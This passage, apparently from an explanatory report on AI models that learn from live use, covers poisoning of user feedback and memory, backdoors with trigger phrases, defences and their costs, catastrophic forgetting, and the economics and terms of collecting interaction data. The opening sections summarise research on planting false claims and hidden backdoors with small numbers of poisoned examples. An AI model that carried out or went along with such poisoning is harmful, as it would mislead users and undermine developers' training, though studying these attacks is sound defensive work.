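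The study shows that one user's votes can change a small model for everyone if a company trains on them without filtering, but it doesn't show that one user could do this to a leading chatbot. The researchers built the attacker's records themselves instead of attacking a live service, and they couldn't test whatever safeguards commercial companies use. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of attempts when asked in the right way, but the researchers didn't train it on votes for that statement.

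### How few poisoned examples are enough

Hillel and colleagues found that an attacker's influence shrank surprisingly little as the amount of honest data grew. In the false-news experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline in 73% of the two-option tests.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, and inserted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, a hidden response called a backdoor. The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016%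 of the largest model's training text. The researchers saw no successful attacks with 100 documents.

They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This is probably because ordinary data almost never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't correct the behavior. A false claim about a well-known company might be harder to plant, because other users would keep voting for accurate answers.

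These attackers wrote the poisoned text themselves, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to votes. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors, so continued learning from honest users might do the same.

Their results also suggest that timing matters. When the researchers put more poisoned examples into each training batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They think a model may have to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of separate times before it learns the behaviour. Each of Composer's training steps took about five hours, so a burst of votes in one afternoon would affect only one or two updates. If the same is true of votes as of poisoned examples, someone attacking a product like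 Composer would have to keep voting for days.

Other evidence on poisoned preferences is mixed. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises PoisonBench, a set of tests in which even small amounts of poisoned preference data changed models' behaviour, and phrases similar to the original trigger often activated backdoors. But *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) mentions an attack that needed a possibly impractical amount of poisoned data, and treats the robustness of training on human feedback as an open question. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a corrupted preference affects a model less directly and less predictably than a corrupted numerical reward does. Preferences are also noisy without an attack, because the judgements are difficult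 and people differ, and this noise makes an attack somewhat harder to detect.

Stored memories can be attacked more quickly. In a product with shared notes, such as GitHub's Copilot Memory, someone who managed to save a false fact, like the wrong download address for a software package, could affect a colleague's next session without any model training. One note might be enough, whereas Hillel and colleagues needed at least 100 votes. But the damage would be limited to one repository, and its owner could delete the note.

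### What the defences cost

Hillel and colleagues call for defences but don't test any. The usual options are limits on each user, checks for unusual votes, delays and trusted raters. Their drawbacks are fairly easy to work out, but there is little evidence on how well they would protect a live product.

**Limits per user** force an attacker to use more accounts. If an attack needs 100 votes and each account can contribute only five, the attacker needs 20 accounts. The limit has to apply over a long period, because in a product that updates five times a day, a limit of five votes per update would let one account cast 100 votes in four days. Strict limits also discard honest feedback from the most active users, who may know the product best. An attacker with enough accounts can still get round the limits, and to enforce them a company has to link votes to identifiable accounts, which reduces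 privacy.

A company can discard votes that differ sharply from other people's or from a model's own assessment. Meta used an automatic classifier for a similar purpose when it trained BlenderBot 3x. But a specialist who corrects a common error also disagrees with most people, and so does anyone reporting something that has only just happened. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that models are worst at recognising the corrections they most need, so using a model to filter votes could remove the most valuable feedback. These checks may also miss coordinated attackers, because their votes can look like a consensus.

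A company could use a narrower check and ignore votes only on answers that merely repeat text the user supplied. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues tested, the model could produce the false claim only after it appeared in the attacker's request. The company would, however, lose feedback on translations, edits and other tasks that involve repeating the user's words. The check would also miss an attacker who found a less direct way to obtain the false answer.

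Waiting a few weeks before training on feedback gives a company time to notice a campaign to manipulate the model, and gives users time to discover whether an answer was right. For example, a traveller who thanked an assistant for cancelling a flight will learn that it wasn't cancelled when the airline charges for it. Delay is one of the few defences that deals with honest mistakes as well as attacks. But the feedback then describes an older version of the model, which is a serious problem for methods that need data from the current version (on-policy data).

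*RLHS* (2025) proposes a way to judge a chatbot's advice by its outcome without waiting for the real one. After a user acts on the advice, for example by buying something, another model simulates what happens next, such as whether the item meets the user's needs. A person or a model then judges the advice in light of the simulated outcome. The judgement can only be as good as the simulation, which may be poor in the unusual cases where the original advice was wrong.

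**Trusted raters.** Paid reviewers can check answers that users can't, as they did for BlenderBot 3x. But they are expensive, see only a sample, and may not know what the user wanted. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who prepare training data.

Checking a random sample of votes is a good way to estimate their overall quality but a poor way to find an attack. If a million votes include 100 malicious ones, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Reviewers would have to focus on suspicious votes or sensitive subjects, but an attacker could choose a subject that nobody had thought to watch.

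Correcting for unrepresentative ratings can also amplify fake ones. In the first example, only 2% of satisfied users left a rating, so a correction that adjusts for this response rate would count each thumbs-up as 50 satisfied users. Ten fake thumbs-up would then count as 500. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that feedback is honest and leave coordinated manipulation to future work. A company using such a correction would need to limit the weight of any one rating, which would make its estimate less accurate.

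Most of these measures also leave less feedback to learn from. That may hardly matter for a product with hundreds of millions of interactions a day, but Kongsilp's results are a reason for caution with a model that learns from one person or a small team. The models with the most careful reader had almost entirely correct lessons, yet by day 60 they had still lost most of what they had learned.

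## Can a model keep learning without losing what it knew?

A learning model can get worse even when its feedback is accurate. When Kongsilp's customer-service model learned only from true successes, mostly airline bookings, it became worse at other kinds of work. This loss of earlier abilities, called catastrophic forgetting, is one of the main obstacles to updating a model's weights from live use.

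### How one task overwrites another

Suppose a coding assistant gives each variable name a score, where 1 means underscores (`customer_id`) and 0 means a capital letter in the middle (`customerId`). Python programmers usually want 1 and JavaScript programmers usually want 0. The model has two weights, u, which applies to every file, and v, which applies only to JavaScript files, so the score is u in Python and u + v in JavaScript.

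The model has already learned Python, and its weights are u = 1 and v = 0. The developer now trains it on JavaScript alone, with a loss of (u + v)². The gradient for each weight is 2(u + v), which starts at 2, so with a learning rate of 0.25 the first step lowers both weights by 0.5.

| | u | v | Python score (should be 1) | JavaScript score (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before JavaScript training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
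| After one update | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weights that suit both languages | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A single update has made the model perfect at JavaScript but undecided in Python. Nothing in the calculation prevented this damage, because the JavaScript loss doesn't measure errors in Python. The gradient split the correction equally between the two weights, although changing v alone would have been enough.

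The last row shows that the model had room for both languages. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* also points out that real networks that forget when they learn two tasks in turn can typically do well on both when trained on them together, so limited capacity isn't usually the basic cause. Even so, Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that forgetting has become less of an issue partly because tasks interfere with one another less in large models.

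Unlike forgetting, loss of plasticity makes a network that has been learning for a long time less able to learn anything new. For example, a unit inside the network may come to output zero for every input. The gradient for the weights that feed it is then zero too, so further training can't revive it. Testers can detect forgetting by repeating an old test, but to detect loss of plasticity they have to teach the same new task to the old network and a fresh one, and compare the results. Many remedies for forgetting reduce plasticity. In the extreme case, freezing all the weights prevents forgetting but also prevents the model from learning.

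### Replaying old data and protecting old weights

The simplest remedy is replay, mixing old examples with the new ones. If each update in the example also includes a Python name, the loss becomes (u − 1)² + (u + v)², and repeated updates move u towards 1 and v towards −1. Replay works, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the more experience a model has, the more old examples it has to replay. The company also has to keep the old data, which is awkward if it consists of customers' conversations.

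Developers can avoid storing old data by penalising changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds this term to the loss for the new task:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ\* is its value at the end of the old task. Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the old answers are to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, F is zero for v because Python never uses it. Training can therefore change v freely, while the penalty pulls u back towards 1.

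Estimating F takes extra computation on the old task, and the developer has to store both F and the old value for every weight. For a model the size of Composer 2, that would be about two trillion extra numbers.

### Adapters and sparse updates

Developers can also restrict which weights change, for example by training only an adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 adapter consists of two matrices, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Multiplying them gives a matrix of the original shape, which the model adds to the original. The adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, or 0.39% of the original's 16,777,216.

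Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. But while the adapter is on, its few weights can affect every answer, so the model can still forget. A company could train a separate adapter for each task, but it would then have to choose the right one for each request. Chan objects that most such solutions work for a single step and don't let learning accumulate.

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to make changes more selective. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one layer with a table of a million memory slots. The model uses only a few of these slots for each token. For each batch of new data, their system finds the 500 slots that the model uses heavily on that batch but rarely on ordinary text, and it updates only those. The comparison with ordinary text matters because some slots help with general skills such as grammar. When the researchers updated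 every slot that the model used on a batch, it still forgot a great deal.

"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, using three training methods. The model's score on a separate set of general questions then fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, by 71% with an adapter (a small set of added weights), and by 11% with sparse updates, which change only a small fraction of the weights. With sparse updates, the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other two methods.

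The difference is large, but isolated facts are probably the easiest things to store in separate slots. A skill such as debugging may depend on changes throughout the model. The original experiment also needed a model built with a memory table from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes that requirement by adding memory layers to models after their main training, and also reports rapid learning with minimal forgetting.

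### Learning from the model's own answers

Forgetting also depends on who wrote the answers that a model learns from. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a Qwen model with three billion weights on maths, chemistry or tool use. Some learned to imitate answers written by others, and the rest used reinforcement learning on their own answers. Both methods could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while imitation did much more damage to them.

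Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The model gives A 30% of the time, B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 60% of the time. Rewarding correct answers raises A and B in proportion, to 75% and 25%. If the developer instead has the model imitate a training set that happens to contain only B, B rises to 100%. The model is now always right in either case, but imitation has changed its answer probabilities far more than the task required, with a KL divergence from the original model of 2.30, compared with 0.92 after the rewards.

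Shenfeld and colleagues found that a version of this distance, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model would forget. In a small image-recognition experiment, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the total change in the weights accounted for only 34%. In the language models, the distance accounted for 71%. A network trained to imitate correct answers chosen to keep the distance as small as possible forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement. The protection therefore seems to come from staying close to the original model, which reinforcement learning tends to do by default.

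The training data may not have to come from the latest version of the model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that a model can avoid much of the forgetting by generating new answers at the start of each pass through the training set. Training on answers that the model generated only once, before any training, led to severe forgetting. A product might therefore limit forgetting without updating its model after every reply.

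By the middle of 2026, however, the idea that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting looked too optimistic. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier studies had often used old datasets that the models might have seen before. They trained a four-billion-weight Qwen model that handles images and text on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in the table, compares each attempt's reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem. GSPO is a variant of it.

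| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO (the researchers' method) | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning with GRPO forgot less than imitation but still forgot a lot, losing 11 points on average compared with 22. CPO is related to elastic weight consolidation but needs less computation. After each task, it marks the weights that moved furthest, on the assumption that the task depends on them, and penalises later changes to those weights. It needs no old data and adds very little computation to training. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights was important.

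Luo and colleagues also dispute the rule from *RL's Razor*, arguing that staying close to the original model on a new task protects an old one only if the two tasks are similar. Adding a penalty for drifting on the current task made their models learn less and didn't consistently improve final accuracy across three model sizes. The disagreement may come partly from the experiments, since the language models in *RL's Razor* each learned one new task, while Luo and colleagues' models learned five in sequence. A product that updates for months is closer to the five-task experiments.

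### Forgetting without a change of task

A model can forget even if its training problems stay the same. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the way GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. Once every attempt succeeds, each reward equals the average, so the problem no longer contributes to the update, and the model can drift away from a solution it had mastered. If it drifts so far that every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal again, and training has no successful attempt from which to relearn the solution.

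To test whether the order of learning was the cause, the researchers saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs. They trained one copy of the starting model to imitate them in their original order and another in random order. On maths problems, a Qwen model trained in the original order solved 23.2% at the first attempt, compared with 26.0% for the shuffled version. With 64 attempts at each problem, the figures were 51.9% and 59.4%. Replaying earlier successes during the ordered training raised the 64-attempt figure by 7.2 points, almost closing the gap. However, in one of the six combinations of model and subject, the original order did slightly better than shuffling on both measures.

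The study also shows how an average can hide forgetting. If each maths problem had kept its best result from any point in training, the ordered model would have improved by 15.6 points. By the end of training it had lost 7.9 of those points, leaving a gain of 7.7. A company that checked only whether a new checkpoint's average score had risen would miss these losses.

### Can self-distillation prevent forgetting?

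Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and many tasks don't have a reliable one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to learn from expert examples while still training on the model's own answers. It uses self-distillation, but the teacher's prompt contains an expert's example instead of a user's follow-up. A single model trained this way learned tool use, science and medical reasoning in turn, and kept the earlier skills. When the model was instead trained to imitate the examples directly, each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began.

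The researchers also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. They tested it on direct questions and on indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

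Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. It also depends on the model being able to learn well from an example in its prompt. On science questions, a model with three billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with imitation, but one with 14 billion did seven points better.

*Denser ≠ Better* found the opposite pattern when training moved from maths to science, tool use and coding. In this study, the teacher saw feedback or one of the model's own successful attempts, rather than an expert's example. The self-distilled model reached 56.4% in maths but fell to 34.4% by the end of the sequence. In tool use it finished at 9.9%, below the 48.9% it had scored before any training. When the teacher changed more quickly, scores fell almost to zero. GRPO reached only 44.7% in maths but finished above the original model in every category.

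This is probably because self-distillation corrects the student at every token, so the student also copies the teacher's mistakes and formatting quirks. Updating the teacher from the student then reinforces those errors. Results are more encouraging with good examples. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, an adapted version of the method from Shenfeld and colleagues was the only one of eight methods to finish at or above its starting score on all three subjects. But users rarely supply expert examples, so the results with noisier teachers may be a better guide to learning from live use.

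### Parts that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the design of the model itself. It compares today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. One part of the model responds to every new token, but the layers that hold most of its long-term knowledge never change after training.

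Their design, Hope, fills the gap between those extremes. Its parts update at different rates, and those that update less often hold information for longer. If a faster part loses something, a slower one may still have it and can help restore it. The researchers, most of them at Google, report promising results in learning new languages and answering questions about new documents, but they present Hope as a proof of concept.

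Sparse memory layers are also at the research stage. Cursor has the closest documented use of these ideas in a product. In its live training loop, Cursor trained Composer on the model's own recent outputs and tested each checkpoint for lost abilities. It also used self-distillation in the main training of Composer 2.5. Neither is evidence that a model can learn for years without forgetting.

### Are weight updates needed at all?

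Some people think developers can avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone. *When Memories Get Good* argues that a long context and written memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. A day's work usually provides so little useful data that training on it would either damage the model or barely change it. But a few pages of notes can record what the model learned that day, and the next version can inherit them.

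The best direct comparison so far supports much of this argument. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen model with nine billion weights on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. Tasks in the same setting had a lot in common, so experience with one could help with the next. The researchers scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task. It could learn by keeping records of past attempts in its context, updating an adapter using GRPO, or both.

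| | No past attempts in context | Best way of keeping past attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Weights updated | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Context alone raised the success rate by 20.6 points, while weight updates alone raised it by 8.2. With past attempts in its context, the model no longer had to keep looking up how the apps worked or where to find things in the code. But it also skipped useful checks, and on database tasks it increasingly submitted an answer without running a query. Adding weight updates restored many of those checks. When asked to divide an electricity bill among roommates, the model succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with context alone and in all 16 with both.

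The experiment was too short to settle the dispute. Each sequence had between 21 and 44 tasks, which favours learning from context because it needs no training. In the longest sequence, on the database, weight updates alone did about as well as the best use of context alone (33.1% and 32.7%). The method with the best overall average stopped storing successful attempts once its allotted space was full. An assistant that works for a year would need some way to keep learning after that.

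For facts, the case for notes is stronger. In the natural disaster experiment, putting the right article in the prompt did slightly better than the best training method, but the researchers always supplied that article, and a real search would sometimes miss it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping earlier work in the context beat dedicated memory systems. The agents still often failed to reuse what they had learned or relied too heavily on what they had just seen.

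Notes can also cause a kind of forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt. Accuracy on financial questions rose by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the method had adapted the prompt to biology. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a rule that an agent learned from one kind of program repair may enter its prompts for other kinds. Keeping separate notes for each kind of task would help, but the system then has to recognise which kind it is facing.

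### The case for putting skills into the weights

The strongest argument for weight updates concerns skills that take a very long time to learn. A learning algorithm can change its weights over millions of steps, and *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model with fixed weights can't reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its temporary internal activity. For example, a beginner can't become an expert at a difficult game by reading notes from a million games, because much of the expert's skill lies in judgements that are hard to write down.

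This claim about the limits of notes rests on argument rather than experiment, and most office work may never reach those limits. The Sokoban experiment described earlier provides some evidence on a much smaller scale, since training on written lessons worked slightly better than keeping the same lessons in the prompt. Mirtaheri and colleagues' finding about skipped checks also suggests that training can improve how a model uses its notes.

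Notes may in turn make weight updates safer. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* presents work on the hypothesis that a model can use its context to identify its task, and so direct an update to the right weights. In the JavaScript example, the update would change v and leave u alone.

### What each approach costs

Saved notes can take a lot of computation to use, even when writing them takes little. If an assistant adds 500 tokens of notes after each task and rereads them all, then after 1,000 tasks every request includes 500,000 extra tokens. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) shows that retrieving a limited number of notes keeps the added tokens constant. With ten notes of 500 tokens, each request would include only 5,000 extra tokens, however many notes the assistant had saved, though it may retrieve the wrong ten.

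Storing knowledge in the weights doesn't lengthen the prompt, but keeping different weights for each customer is expensive. For a model the size of Composer 2, separate copies for 1,000 teams would take up about 1,000 terabytes. Providers also save money by processing many customers' requests together with one set of weights, which they couldn't do if every team had its own model.

Personal weights take up much less storage as adapters. If a model had 200 matrices of the size described earlier, a rank-8 adapter for all of them would have 13.1 million weights and take up about 26 megabytes. Adapters for a thousand teams would need only 26 gigabytes. Requests could still share the main model, although the server would have to load each team's adapter and do a little extra calculation for it.

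Some investors think this is worth paying for. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* profiles Engram, a start-up that wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model holds as much knowledge of the company as an employee of several years. Jessy Lin, who led the sparse memory study, is one of its founders. Engram will have to deal with another problem that keeping the knowledge in notes largely avoids. An adapter works only with the model it was trained with, so somebody has to retrain every team's adapter each time the main model is replaced.

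## Why do firms gather interaction data, and on what terms?

Engram wants to sell each customer a model that has learned from that customer's own work. Most AI companies gather interaction data, the records of what users ask and how they respond, because they expect it to improve the model they sell to everyone. Investors often describe this as a loop in which more users produce more data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. If the loop were strong enough, the largest company would keep pulling ahead of its rivals.

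The economists Hagiu and Wright argue in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that executives and investors often wrongly assume customer data will give a company an unbeatable lead.

### Two kinds of learning from customers

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes across-user learning, which pools data from many customers, from within-user learning, which improves a product for one customer as that customer keeps using it. Cursor's live training of Composer is across-user learning. A coding assistant that saves notes about one team's naming rules is doing within-user learning.

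Pooled data gives a new customer a reason to choose the company with the most customers. Notes about one team give that team a reason to stay, because a rival's assistant would have to learn the team's rules from scratch, but the notes are of no use to anyone else.

A new chatbot user helps the others only if the company collects informative data, trains on it successfully and releases the result, whereas a telephone network becomes more useful as soon as another person joins. This is one reason to accept Hagiu and Wright's view, in *Data-enabled learning*, that data usually locks customers in less than ordinary network effects do.

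In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright discuss seven factors that determine whether a firm's advantage from data lasts. They include how much the data adds to a product that is already good, how soon more data stops helping, how quickly the data goes out of date, and whether rivals can get similar data or copy the improvements.

### When a larger rival's data matters

Suppose two companies sell coding assistants, and one has ten times as many records of every kind of request. Suppose also that, for each kind of request, the percentage of wrong answers is 10 + 50/√n, where n is the number of records. The 10 stands for mistakes that this sort of data can't fix. The formula is invented, but it has the usual shape, in which each further improvement takes more data than the last.

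| Kind of request | Smaller company | Larger company | Difference in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 100,000 records, 10.16% wrong | 1,000,000 records, 10.05% wrong | 0.11 points |
| Rare | 10 records, 25.8% wrong | 100 records, 15.0% wrong | 10.8 points |

An extra 900,000 records of a common request lower its error rate too little for any customer to notice, while an extra 90 records of a rare one lower its error rate a lot. If rare requests are 2% of the total, the larger company's overall error rate is 0.3 points lower. If they are 30%, it is 3.3 points lower, which might be enough to win customers.

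Data also goes out of date. If programming tools change so fast that only the last month's records are useful, ten years of older records are useless. A newcomer that attracted as many users could catch up in a month, though it would first need another way to attract them.

### What search engines show

Search is the best real-world test, because search engines have learned from clicks for decades and a US court has examined the results. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and in 13 months it gathered as much user data as Microsoft's Bing would in more than 17 years.

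The gap was especially wide for rare queries. One analysis in the case covered 3.7 million different phrases that people had typed into Google or Bing. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. The court accepted that this kind of data helps a search engine, particularly with rare queries.

The same litigation also produced good evidence of diminishing returns. One of Google's newer ranking models gave better results than earlier ones with a hundredth of the training data. A better method can therefore replace a great deal of data, so a large lead in data is less secure than it looks.

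In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to share part of its search index, and some of its data on queries and clicks, with qualified competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or share its advertising data. Google appealed in January 2026.

Sharing the data might have only a limited effect by itself, even if Microsoft received all of Google's click and query data. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues paid a group of Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and 33% then preferred to keep it. The researchers estimated that Bing's market share would rise by 15 percentage points if people had accurate beliefs about it and nothing discouraged them from switching. Habit and default settings seem to explain much of Google's lead, and Google paid other companies more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine.

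Hagiu and Wright warn that forcing companies to share data may leave customers worse off overall. One possible reason is that companies often offer low prices to win customers whose data they want, and they would have less reason to do so if they had to hand that data to rivals.

### How well the loop works for AI assistants

Adding users gives AI assistant companies less usable training data than one might expect. Companies normally promise business customers not to train on their data, so a large contract can bring in revenue without adding any training examples. Much of the remaining feedback is hard to use, as Li and colleagues found with real users' comments.

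Interaction data does improve models, but often only slightly. Composer's live training loop, for example, improved its two main quality measures by only 2% to 3%. Instead of using live data, rivals can pay experts to write examples, or they can build simulated tasks with automatic tests, as Cursor did for most of Composer's training.

Better models attract users, at least among programmers, who can often switch models from a menu. But a company can lose these users just as easily when a rival releases something better. Stored notes and habits make people slower to switch, which is again the effect of within-user learning.

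Interaction data is probably more valuable in coding than in any other field, because programmers use an assistant for hours a day, react to its suggestions at once, and can test whether the code works.

### Why did SpaceX buy Cursor?

SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Two months later it obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing, gives data from Cursor's users as one reason for the deal. Programmers who use Cursor leave a record of their prompts, repeated attempts and decisions about how to structure software. SpaceX told investors that it expected this record to improve its own model, Grok, and stressed that coding data is rich in context and verifiable.

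This passage clearly states the data argument, but only as an expectation without a figure. It also lists other benefits, including a new way to offer SpaceX's models to developers. Analysts and reporters have given several explanations that don't depend on data.

The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that more than 3,000 customers each pay Cursor at least $100,000 a year. Cursor's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in February to $3 billion by the end of April. The Associated Press (2026) thought access to the expert engineers who use Cursor was probably part of its appeal to SpaceX.

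The Decoder reports that xAI had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff. Musk had been moving people from Starlink and Tesla to replace them.

**Computing power** explains Cursor's side of the deal better than SpaceX's. When the partnership began, Cursor announced that its training had been "bottlenecked by compute". *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026) reports that, on completion, Cursor looked forward to using "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (GPUs are the chips that train AI models).

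Cursor also depended on its competitors. The research firm IDC (2026) observed that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models behind much of Cursor's product while offering competing coding tools. As long as Cursor paid them for each use, its costs grew along with its sales. Cursor therefore had good reason to want its own models and a rich owner, whatever its data was worth.

The $60 billion SpaceX paid for Cursor doesn't show how much the data was worth. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), an investment research note, calculated that the price was 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue of $2 billion. It was 20 times April's figure of $3 billion. PitchBook also noted that Cursor's own fundraising had valued the company at $50 billion, so SpaceX paid 20% more. The extra $10 billion doesn't measure the data's value, because other investors would have counted the data too, and buyers usually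 pay more to control a company.

SpaceX began to benefit from Cursor's data before it owned the company. Grok 4.5, which learned from that data, came out in July, but the purchase took effect only on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). If SpaceX had not exercised its option to buy Cursor, it would have owed Cursor $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. Buying Cursor secured future access to the data and kept it from other buyers, but it also brought SpaceX the company's customers, engineers and product.

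SpaceX gives data an even smaller role in its general account of competition in AI. Its prospectus describes a self-reinforcing loop that starts with cheaper computing, which allows better models and so attracts more users. SpaceX also told investors that leadership in AI would depend on expanding computing capacity quickly. Cursor's data was probably one real motive among several. Neither company has published a comparison of Grok versions trained with and without that data, which would show how much it added.

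### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company earned this sum in the first half of the year from subscriptions and metered use, and nothing from advertising. Anthropic therefore gains from users' data only if the data improves its products or helps it prevent misuse. A company that sells ads can also profit from conversations by learning what to advertise, as Meta began to do with people's chats with its assistant in December 2025.

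Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", which here means using AI to build better AI. None of Mowshowitz's ten main points from the filing is about an advantage from users' conversations. The points are one commentator's selection, but they suggest that Anthropic didn't make such an advantage central to its case.

According to Mowshowitz, page 49 of the filing discusses customers' difficulties with data retention for Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Mowshowitz lists these difficulties among several likely reasons for slower growth in the third quarter, when revenue still rose 45% over three months.

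The dispute was about storing data, which is separate from training on it. Anthropic worried that people could use models such as Fable for cyberattacks, which records help to detect. In September, TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* described a new arrangement in which automated monitoring would run on the customer's own cloud systems. By late November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). For a business with trade secrets, a promise not to train on its data may be worth little if the data still leaves its systems.

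### The terms that users accept

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic did not generally train its models on consumers' chats. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* then let people on Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether to allow this, including when they use its coding tool, Claude Code, through those plans. Anthropic may keep new and resumed conversations for up to five years if they allow training, and usually keeps them for 30 days if they refuse. The change did not apply to business, government or education plans, or to the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

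Anthropic said this gave users a choice, and formally it did. But the news site techyes described a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print below it, a training switch that was already on. Someone who clicked the button without reading further would have agreed to the training as well, so the click is weak evidence of what that person wanted.

The switch doesn't cover every conversation either. Anthropic's notice on model training lists conversations submitted as feedback or flagged for breaking its usage policy as further sources of training data. A user who has refused training may not realise that pressing thumbs-down can send a conversation to the company for training.

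GitHub made a similar change on 24 April 2026. Since then, it has used the prompts, suggestions and surrounding code of people on Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans to train models unless they opt out. The change doesn't apply to Copilot Business or Enterprise, so a programmer may have protection on an employer's account that they lack on a personal one.

The table compares the terms of several services, and each row is dated because companies revise their terms often. Anthropic, for example, replaced its January 2026 privacy policy in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

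| Service and date of terms | Training by default? | Storage, review or sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max (late 2025) | User must choose, but the switch starts on | Up to five years with permission, normally 30 days without |
| ChatGPT Free and Plus (2025) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes a chat, then normally up to 30 more days |
| Google's Gemini app (2025) | Yes, unless the user stops it from saving activity | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers read |
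| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ (April 2026) | Yes, unless the user opts out | GitHub may share data with its parent company, Microsoft |
| OpenAI's business plans and API (2025) | No, unless the customer opts in | API records normally last up to 30 days |
| Gemini API, free use (2025) | Yes | Human reviewers may read the data |
| Gemini API, paid use (2025) | No | Google keeps records for a limited time to detect misuse |

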